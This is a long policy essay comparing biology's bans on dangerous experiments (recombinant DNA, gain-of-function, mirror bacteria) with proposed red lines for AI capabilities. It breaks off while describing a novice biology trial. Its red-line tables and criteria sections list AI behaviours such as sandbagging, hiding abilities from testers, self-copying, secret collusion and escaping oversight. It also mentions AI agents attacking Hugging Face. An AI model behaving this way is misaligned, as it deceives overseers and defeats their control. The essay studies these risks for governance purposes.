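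## How biology decides which experiments not to do

Since 1974, biologists have been naming experiments that nobody should do. They had no formal proof, and usually had only an argument about what might go wrong and very little data. The history of their lists shows how much evidence a profession has asked for in practice, and what happened when it got better evidence.

### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

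In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, known as recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it whenever they divided. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had pioneered the technique, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that they did not already have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

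Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that they were judging potential risks, because few data existed on actual ones, and that the pause would mean losing some worthwhile research. But they could describe how harm might occur. Laboratories mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so escaped bacteria might carry a new gene into people. Researchers seem to have kept to the pause, probably partly because Berg's group asked only for a delay and few laboratories could yet do the work.

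In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger, including physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They also listed a few experiments that nobody should attempt with the containment then available, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Neither the risks nor the benefits had been demonstrated at the time. The meeting's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) notes that the new techniques had no practical application yet, although the scientists expected them to become very useful.

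Evidence came in 1979, when Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and their colleagues reported that mice did not become infected when given bacteria into which the team had put the DNA of a mouse virus. Regulators relaxed most of the restrictions over the following years. Researchers could test the original fear because the experiment was small, took place in a sealed laboratory, and used a virus whose natural host was a mouse.

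The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* records complaints that a small interest group was promoting itself and that the process frightened the public needlessly. The official guidelines that followed in 1976 bound only institutions that took federal money for such research, and American rules still have this gap.

### From review to prohibition

In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Neither a list of forbidden aims nor a list of human diseases would have covered the experiment, because the researchers were not trying to defeat a vaccine and mousepox is not a human disease.

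The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) proposed listing results instead. Its seven classes of "experiments of concern" were those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more harmful, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. A biologist planning one would need approval from a biosafety committee like those that already oversaw recombinant DNA work at about 400 American institutions. The report favored better communication between scientists and government agencies over prohibiting areas of research.

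Influenza research soon tested that preference. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered an avian influenza virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as people do. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work. The pause lasted a year while governments reviewed their rules. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017 after setting up a review procedure.

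Nobody had shown that the altered viruses would spread between people, and testing this would have been unethical. Supporters expected the research to improve vaccines and the monitoring of wild viruses, while critics feared an accident. Published estimates of the chance that such work would start a pandemic differed by many orders of magnitude. Both pauses ended because new procedures were in place. That met the condition for lifting a temporary halt, but it didn't settle how dangerous the experiments are.

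A stricter American policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The deadline passed in early September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

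The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared nearly eleven months late. It prohibits federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research is meant to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results, and the consequences for society could be serious. The seven results closely match those in American rules from 2012, and most also resemble the 2004 classes. But the 2012 rules covered only 15 listed agents and toxins, and required only oversight. The new policy drops the list of agents, and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move to an approach centred on potential consequences.

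A second tier covers research that could produce one of the seven results. The policy treats a result as a real possibility if scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Before an agency can fund such work, a single independent body must review it and advise whether it stays outside the banned category. Applicants must submit a plan of precautions that prevents the dangerous result from occurring at all, so a plan for producing it safely doesn't qualify. This is abstention in the strict sense, although according to a footnote, possible medical benefits should be weighed.

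Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The effect depends largely on how reviewers interpret "serious consequences", because ordinary vaccine research can also change which species a virus infects. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The executive order's suspension of potentially dangerous research stays in force until they have issued it and the review body is working.

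### The case against an organism nobody has made

The policy lists the creation of mirror organisms, which do not yet exist, under research that makes an agent more harmful.

Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse them all. Evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot flip every molecule at once, so a mirror organism could not evolve from existing life and will exist only if somebody builds one.

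*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article by 38 researchers, argued that nobody should build a mirror organism. It concentrated on bacteria, the simplest likely case, and was released with a 299-page technical report. Most of the researchers were at first sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to build such an organism. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018 and now want such work to stop.

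They had no mirror bacterium to study and wanted to prevent anyone from making one, so they reasoned from measurements others had already made. A molecule and its mirror image have practically the same chemistry, so a mirror bacterium with suitable food should grow as well as the ordinary bacterium it copies. Many bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. These nutrients are common in the environment and inside animals, so a mirror bacterium could plausibly grow outside a laboratory.

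Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not recognise mirror bacteria. Researchers can safely study mirror proteins, because proteins do not reproduce. Experiments show that these proteins resist being cut up for inspection by the immune system and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through the skin and the gut, and in a healthy animal the immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply unchecked. Viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them.

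Adamala and her co-authors concluded that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not expect containment to remove the danger. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and another group could fairly easily remove it. Treatments might protect some people and crops, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

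The evidence for each step is stronger than the evidence for the whole chain, which nobody has observed. The 38 scientists call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", but they can still justify not making mirror bacteria because they see so little to gain. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without the bacteria, so a ban on the organism gives up few benefits, and even a small chance of irreversible harm to much of life on Earth outweighs them. Allowing for a mistake in the argument lowers the estimated risk here, whereas it raised the estimate for the physics experiments. But even a 1% chance that the whole argument is right would be far too large a risk for that benefit.

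The proposed ban is narrow. It covers research that aims to create mirror bacteria or two precursors: a full mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. The proposal would add no restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs or research, and it would let most work on non-mirror artificial cells continue. It would also allow studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, and work on detecting mirror bacteria in case prevention fails. None of this requires making a mirror organism, so researchers can keep testing the argument for the ban while observing it.

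### Where to draw the line on mirror life

Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University, objected in *Nature* that restrictions would be premature. His laboratory took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, and he thinks success is still years away. A living mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of correctly assembled mirror components, and nobody can yet build even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. If such distant dangers justified a moratorium, he argues, many other sciences would need one too.

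Zhu also questions the biology. The complex sugars on a bacterium's surface vary more in handedness than proteins do, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do. It would also start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the available nutrients, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges. These points could lower the estimated risk considerably, but they don't show that it is low enough. How far off a mirror bacterium is also has little bearing on how bad the result would be.

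Zhu writes that prohibiting the creation of dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but he disagrees about timing. He would let governments update the rules as knowledge accumulates, and would treat the first ordinary self-replicating cell assembled from biological parts as a checkpoint. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so he expects legislators would still have time to act.

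*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, rejects this kind of adaptive governance. It argues that there are few reliable warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It recommends that the United States renounce mirror life, even if it suspects other countries of pursuing it, and start early on laws and treaties because they take so long. The study accepts the earlier scientists' warning as a reason to plan, so it adds an argument about timing but no independent evidence about the biology.

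At a workshop in Washington in September 2025, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it could open a path to self-replication, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Zhu is trying to build such a ribosome and expects it to speed up drug discovery. Other participants doubted that the step from a ribosome to an organism would be short. One speaker wanted unambiguous technical milestones at which work would stop for review, while another thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. The workshop did not seek a consensus.

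Banning the creation of a mirror cell prevents almost no useful work while nobody can make one. Banning earlier steps, closer to ordinary chemistry, gives more warning but prevents more useful work. Whether to ban making a mirror ribosome is disputed because the ribosome would be valuable in itself but might also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

### Agents, procedures and results

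The biological lists name three different kinds of thing, and each choice has a typical weakness.

| What the list names | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | The 15 agents and toxins in the American rules of 2012 | A researcher can check the list in a minute | It misses anything new, including a mirror organism |
| Procedures | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria, in 1974 | A researcher knows before starting whether the rule applies | Another method may lead to the same danger |
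| Expected results | The seven results in the American policy of 2026 | It covers agents and methods that nobody has thought of | Somebody has to predict the result, and the prediction may be wrong |

The 2026 policy deals with wrong predictions by adding a duty to stop. A scientist whose project turns out to fall in the banned category must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal funding for up to five years. The mousepox researchers could have complied with this rule, but it would not have prevented their discovery.

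Most of the lists can be revised. The White House science office must review the 2026 policy at least every four years, and Adamala and her co-authors would reconsider their ban if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. A revisable ban has to leave researchers some way to collect that evidence without doing the forbidden experiment.

Decisions about dangerous experiments have gradually moved away from the people who do them. Berg's group consisted of researchers in the field. The 2004 report relied on committees at each institution, and the 2026 policy adds a government-wide body whose members must have no conflicts of interest. But the scientist applying for funding still makes the first judgement about whether a project is dangerous. To discourage applicants from understating the danger, the central body may audit up to a quarter of the applications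 that report none.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The case against creating mirror life resembles the case against testing a very capable AI agent, because in both the decisive test might cause the disaster it was meant to rule out. Biologists made their case without running that test, which suggests that a well-supported explanation of how the harm would occur can justify not doing an experiment.

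The biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. Chemical symmetry let them predict how an organism that nobody had made would grow, and they could study its proteins one at a time without any risk that the proteins would multiply. AI researchers have no comparable law for predicting what a larger system will be able to do. Smaller systems provide some evidence, but they are not parts of the larger one as proteins are parts of a cell.

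Mirror life and AI differ most in how the danger arises. A mirror organism would require years of deliberate work on components that ordinary biology does not produce, so banning research that aims to create one prevents most of the danger. A dangerous AI capability can arise from general training, with no separate project for a regulator to refuse. Whether a dangerous ability can be separated from useful ones therefore matters much more for AI than for mirror life.

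The accidental mousepox virus is a closer parallel to AI training. A duty to halt and report unexpected results could apply to AI developers too, if they also had to look for such results. The Australian researchers could see that their mice had died, but a new ability in an AI system may go unnoticed until someone tests for it.

The American policy is enforced mainly through grants, and it acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would take further legislation. The leading AI companies pay for their own experiments, so a similar rule for AI would have to be legally binding from the start.

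Biological rules can also restrict laboratory work without restricting dangerous knowledge. The 2026 policy generally exempts purely computational research, even when it designs new biological agents, and applies once somebody proposes to make one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology. This approach works as long as a design has to be made in a laboratory before it can hurt anyone. A program for attacking computer networks needs no such step, so a rule for AI that applied only at the physical stage would often come too late.

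## Criteria for putting a capability on the list

The drafters of a red-line list need criteria for choosing among dangerous AI capabilities, because few are as easy to single out or give up as mirror bacteria. Nobody is likely to build a mirror bacterium by accident, and chemists can do most useful work without one.

In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and his colleagues say red lines should have three properties. Clarity means that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that crossing the line causes severe harm and plainly violates social norms. Universality means that the line applies consistently across contexts, countries and times.

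Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, sets five requirements for a "tripwire", a capability that obliges a developer to have strong safeguards and, if necessary, to delay its work until they are in place. The capability must have a plausible way to cause harm, the potential damage without safeguards must be very high, and the safeguards must be difficult to provide. It must also be a capability that could emerge fairly soon, and its description must be exact enough to guide the design of tests. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which readers may want to keep in mind when considering his view of the downsides of delay.

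Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to advise governments and companies on where a risk becomes intolerable. They would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than wait for better data.

None of these three proposals was written to keep developers from experimenting with a capability at all. A rule about behaviour still lets a developer build a dangerous system as long as it behaves well, and a tripwire mostly calls for safeguards. Someone drafting a red-line list can still draw on all three to ask how severe and lasting the harm would be, whether the experiment itself could cause it, and whether anyone can measure the capability. The drafter also has to ask whether the red line is set early enough, whether developers can leave the capability out without losing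 useful ones, and what benefits would be lost by abstaining.

### Severity and irreversibility

Karnofsky looks for capabilities with a non-trivial chance of causing a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of causing one that costs more than $10 billion. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost an estimated total of about $10 billion, and estimates of the output lost to Covid-19 run to trillions. He counts only the damage that would remain after people responded. If AI made fraud much easier, for example, banks would notice the first cases and improve their defences, perhaps before the losses became very large.

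The Berkeley definition of an intolerable risk is much broader and includes severe harm to human rights, greater inequality and "unwelcome" changes in a society's values. Raman and colleagues argue that attention to future catastrophes can distract from harm that AI is already doing. Their concern is a good reason to regulate a biased hiring system but a weak reason not to build one, because a company can withdraw the system and compensate the people it rejected.

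Whether a harm is irreversible therefore matters as well as how large it is. A harm is irreversible if people can neither stop nor repair it once they notice it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives a capability priority only if its risk is "instantaneous or irremediable". The "or" is important because people could lose control of AI systems slowly and still be unable to regain it.

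Severity is easy to confuse with difficulty. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno distinguishes them using gates and ladders. A gate is the point at which a particular harm, such as the release of a lethal virus, becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is everything they can use to reach that point, including money, expertise, materials and facilities. AI can add to these resources but seldom supplies all of them.

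In biology, for example, AI has been shown to help non-experts with planning but not with laboratory work. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a live virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 per cent of people could do this with the internet alone, about 34 per cent could with the model. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a series of practical steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones may do better.

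A drafter needs to estimate separately how bad a harm would be and how many more people a capability would enable to cause it. A harm can be both enormous and very hard to bring about, as with a nuclear weapon, which requires enriched uranium that AI cannot supply. The number of people able to cause a harm can also change even if the AI system doesn't. Suppose 1,000 people want to release a virus, and 50 of them have a laboratory but no expertise, while the rest have neither. An AI adviser that replaces the expertise puts the release within reach of those 50. If laboratory equipment later becomes cheap, the same adviser may put it within reach of all 1,000.

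### Danger in the experiment itself

A capability can be catastrophic in the wrong hands and still be safe to test. To find out whether an AI system could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, Karnofsky suggests giving people tasks of similar difficulty with a pathogen that cannot spread between humans. He mentions a precedent from the 1960s, the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. They worked on paper, so there was no risk of an explosion, but the laboratory then had to keep the design secret.

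For a capability like this, the main dangers are release and theft, so a ban on release combined with strict security may be enough, and testing can continue. But if an agent acts on its own and could do irreversible damage whenever a test gave it a real opportunity, the ban has to start at testing, or at training if the developer can't securely contain the finished system.

A red-line list also needs a stricter version of Karnofsky's requirement that safeguards be difficult. He means safeguards such as making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests, or protecting it from thieves with inside help. If these are difficult but achievable, a developer can wait until they are in place. Full abstention makes sense only when no available safeguard would reduce the risk enough.

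In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for the model's release. The company already agreed that the capability was dangerous, so anyone who thinks it should have abstained has to show that those safeguards were inadequate.

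### Measurability

Raman and colleagues want a threshold specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed it. But Jackson and colleagues found in 2026 that most thresholds were still qualitative or based on capability alone. An early OpenAI threshold, for example, depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making a weapon, which left evaluators to decide how much improvement was meaningful.

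Karnofsky's remedy is the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that anyone could run in practice. For weapons advice, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. This would be slow and expensive, but evaluators could use it to design cheaper tests for arguing that a model lacks the capability, such as a quiz on laboratory methods that the full task requires. A model that passes the quiz may still fail the full task. If a model passes the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks developers should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability.

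A list also needs a rule for uncertain results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had reached it. In the meantime, the company paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. If a red line applied only to confirmed crossings, a developer could have carried on as before during those weeks and would have had a reason to delay confirmation.

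Making a red line more precise can weaken its connection to the danger it is meant to prevent. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) presents interviews with researchers who disagreed about whether red lines would work for AI that automates AI research. One told the interviewers: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. For example, the number of hacking puzzles a model solves is easy to count, but a developer could keep that number low while the model became better at real attacks. Drafters can reduce this problem by defining the danger in general terms and treating the puzzle score as evidence of it.

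Universality can also conflict with clarity. Russell and his colleagues concede in the World Economic Forum article that their examples of defamation and discrimination fall short of universality, because the law on both differs between countries. Governments may find it easier to agree when they leave the terms vague. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026). But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major.

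Even campaigners for red lines have produced different lists. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares the areas chosen at the Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI governance, with those on which the Global Call's workshops converged. The Athens list includes AI control of critical infrastructure, as well as human rights and justice, but the other list has neither. Such disagreement makes a treaty harder to negotiate, but it is not evidence that a capability is safe. A drafter should therefore use universality to judge which entries could become international law, not which capabilities are dangerous.

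### Before the point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment at which people can still prevent the harm. The line has to come earlier, because people need time to notice that someone has crossed it and to respond. If an ability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to respond, the ability will grow eightfold in that year, so the line has to be at one-eighth of the level at which it would be too late to act. Raman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to self-replication. They want the threshold several levels below the point at which a system can copy itself unaided.

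A system may be unremarkable when it crosses a red line. If abilities grow gradually, the line's exact position will look somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit does, and a developer just above it can fairly say that its system hardly differs from one just below. But the alternative is to wait for an unmistakable warning, which may not come until after the point of no return.

A red line can also drift if regulators compare each new model with the ones already available. If they allow each model to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the permitted danger after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, especially for models that people can download. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with search engines and textbooks in a given year, prevents this drift.

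A red-line list should not be limited to capabilities that might emerge soon. Karnofsky's preference for such capabilities suits his purpose, since companies can prepare for only so many dangers at once. But people can more easily agree to give up a capability while it is still distant, because no company has built a business on it and no customer relies on it. The case for banning mirror bacteria early relied on this. The drawback is that nobody can describe a distant AI capability very precisely, so an early line will often be harder to measure.

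### Separability

A dangerous capability is separable if developers can leave it out of a system and keep most of the useful ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives a reason to expect that this will often be difficult. To reassure its rivals that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, the United States could promise to build only systems that lack certain abilities, such as designing radically new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. But these abilities may arise as by-products when systems become more capable in general, in which case developers would have to remove or suppress them.

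This is an argument about how AI develops, which Patell and Guest did not test experimentally. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported significant advances in programming and cybersecurity together in Astra, which is consistent with the argument. One model isn't enough to show that the two abilities always advance together, and OpenAI also had reasons to want a model that was good at security work. But the abilities might be hard to separate, because a programmer who understands why code fails already knows much of what an attacker needs.

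Capabilities probably vary a great deal in how easily they can be separated from the rest of a model. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, and a model that never saw them will lack some specific knowledge. A general skill such as planning is much harder to leave out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is no substitute for leaving a capability out, because someone who steals the model can cheaply undo that training, as Patell and Guest note.

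They also describe two ways for a capability to return after developers have removed it. A system that can't design weapons may still make a scientific discovery that people use in a weapon. A system without the forbidden ability may also help build a successor that has it. A ban on the ability in one model therefore does little unless it also covers the successors that model helps build.

Poor separability makes abstention more expensive, though the capability is just as dangerous. Suppose a system worth $10 billion has an ability that could cause a $100 trillion loss. If developers can remove the ability and lose only 2 per cent of the system's value, abstaining costs $200 million, and the *B*/*L* rule justifies it when the chance of the loss is at least 1 in 500,000. If they have to give up the whole system, the chance must be 50 times higher, at least 1 in 10,000.

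### What abstaining would cost

Karnofsky would in principle require precautions to prevent enough expected damage to outweigh their downsides, including the delay of AI's benefits, and he calls this a high bar. Raman and colleagues write instead that intolerable risks are absolute and that no benefit could justify accepting them. The two positions are closer than they sound, because someone must first decide which risks are intolerable, and the weighing ends only once everyone has agreed. Raman and colleagues want regulators to explain how to weigh benefits against risks that are approaching the intolerable level. If a drafter declared a capability intolerable before comparing it with the alternatives, the label would hide that comparison.

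A ban also takes away the protection a capability could provide. After the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. A ban on AI with advanced security skills would have made that harder. Another criterion is how quickly people can build defences without the capability. Raman and colleagues suggest drawing a firm line earlier for biological and nuclear dangers than for cyberattacks, because a software patch is usually quicker and cheaper to produce than a physical defence.

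### The false alarm over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. The company released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

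GPT-2 would not have met most of the criteria for a ban. Fake news can do damage, but nobody had credibly described how GPT-2's text could lead to a catastrophe. Testing the model endangered no one. There was no agreed measure of how convincing a text generator had to be before it became too dangerous, and GPT-2's ability to write plausible lies could not be separated from its ability to write plausible text of any kind.

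The staged release was still a reasonable precaution. It delayed full publication by about nine months, but OpenAI could not have recalled every copy of the model once it was published. A ban on models at the level of GPT-3, the much larger successor that OpenAI announced in 2020, would have done far more harm, because it would have blocked the development of the AI assistants that hundreds of millions of people now use. Even some campaigners for red lines accept that trying to ban such models would probably have been a mistake. They worry that banning something that turns out to be harmless would make the next warning less credible.

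Someone who expects advanced AI to end in disaster may still favor a ban at GPT-3's level, because it would have come well before any point of no return and would have prevented the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the same argument supports almost any early line, including a ban on GPT-2 or on the computers that trained it, so drafters need the criteria of severity and cost to stop the line from moving ever earlier. These criteria are easy to apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because we now know what those models could do. In 2019, drafters would have had to rely on forecasts, and one who overestimated the harm from fake text could have applied the criteria carefully and still reached the wrong answer.

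### All of the criteria, or enough of them?

Drafters still have to decide how to combine the criteria. They could list a capability only if it meets every criterion, or add up scores so that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

The table gives four abilities invented scores from 0 to 5 on each criterion, where a higher score always means a stronger case for listing. The first rule requires at least 3 on every criterion, and the second requires a total of at least 20 out of 30.

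| Ability | Severity | Danger in the experiment | Measurability | Early enough | Separability | Low cost of abstaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over satellites | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Designing crop diseases | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Hiding abilities from testers | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 22 |
| Writing limericks | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The first rule puts satellites and crop diseases on the list. The second puts satellites, hiding abilities and limericks on it. Limericks score well enough to be listed because they are easy to recognise and the world could manage without AI versions of them, but banning them would be absurd. Tripling the weight given to severity, while keeping the pass mark at two-thirds of the maximum, removes limericks and adds crop diseases. This list is better, but the drafter reached it by adjusting the weights until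 the result looked sensible, and someone with other aims could adjust them differently.

Requiring every criterion also leaves out the ability to hide from testers, because testers have trouble measuring it. That difficulty is part of what makes the ability dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, gives a capability full treatment only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company put autonomous replication and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) in a secondary category for risks that it understood less well or couldn't yet evaluate properly. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so the rule may change.

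A capability should be listed only if it has a credible route to severe and irreversible harm and available safeguards would leave too much risk. The other criteria can determine what the entry says. If only release is dangerous, the entry should ban release and allow testing. If nobody can measure the capability directly, the entry can limit something measurable, such as computing power, though this will block some harmless systems. The drafter should also weigh the risk against the benefits that would be lost and the difficulty of separating the capability from harmless ones.

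In the invented example, limericks fail immediately. Hiding abilities from testers remains a candidate despite scoring 1 for measurability, but the drafter would have to show that the danger justifies a cruder limit, which would also block harmless systems.

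## The capabilities most often proposed, tested against the criteria

Most proposed red lines concern the same few dangers, but their wording varies so much that two lists can address the same danger and forbid different things. Scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) named five red lines in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from their Beijing meeting in March 2024. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* later held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six domains came up at every one. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* sorts into seven domains the ideas of 76 experts who met behind closed doors in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, held in London that year. The individual red lines had notable support in the discussion groups, though not full consensus.

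The table shows what each list would forbid and whether the wording describes a capability, a behaviour or a use. "At release" means the line applies only when a developer deploys the system.

| Subject | Beijing statement (2024) | Global Call (2025, six domains of 2026) | Athens Roundtable (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Substantially increasing anyone's ability to design them (capability) | Systems that facilitate their development (capability, at release) | Answers that help malicious actors develop them (behaviour) |
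| Computer attacks | Being able to carry out seriously damaging attacks alone (capability) | Agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure (capability, at uncontrolled release) | Models capable of hidden messaging (capability, at release); outside models' access to sensitive data (use) |
| Self-copying | Being able to copy itself without human approval and assistance (capability) | Developing or deploying systems that can do so without authorisation (capability) | A named risk without a red line of its own |
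| Escape from oversight | Unduly increasing its own power (behaviour); being able to mislead its overseers consistently (capability) | Developing systems that people cannot shut down at once (partly capability) | Rewriting itself while running, secret collusion (behaviour); access to its own hardware or to large funds (use) |
| Persuasion | None | Systems that exceed human experts and manipulate large populations (capability and use, at release) | Systems with superhuman persuasion (capability, at release) |
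| Children's safety | None | Abuse images, hidden or manipulative contact with minors (use) | Joined with manipulation in one domain (mostly behaviour) |
| Autonomous weapons | None | Killing without meaningful human control (use) | The same, and nuclear launch by AI (mostly use) |
| Critical infrastructure | None | None | Control without human intervention (use) |
| Human rights and justice | None | None | AI-decided criminal sentences, political surveillance (use) |

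The two lists are not independent, so their overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The Athens session was one of the Global Call's six workshops, and The Future Society helps manage that campaign.

The differences in wording also matter. A model that is able to help a weapon-maker but reliably refuses would violate the Beijing line on weapons and comply with the Athens one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that legislators prohibit what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. A legislature could adopt most of the last four rows of the table as prohibitions on conduct. The first five rows are harder to adopt because somebody has to establish what a system can do.

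### Designing weapons of mass destruction

The Beijing line covers helping people to "design" such weapons, which fits biology poorly because someone who wanted to start an epidemic could try to reproduce a known virus without designing anything. Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2), according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial set of notes on the policy. The notes say a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

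The best evidence about amateurs is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience could use an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters switched off. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was a common gene-carrying one that is not known to cause disease.

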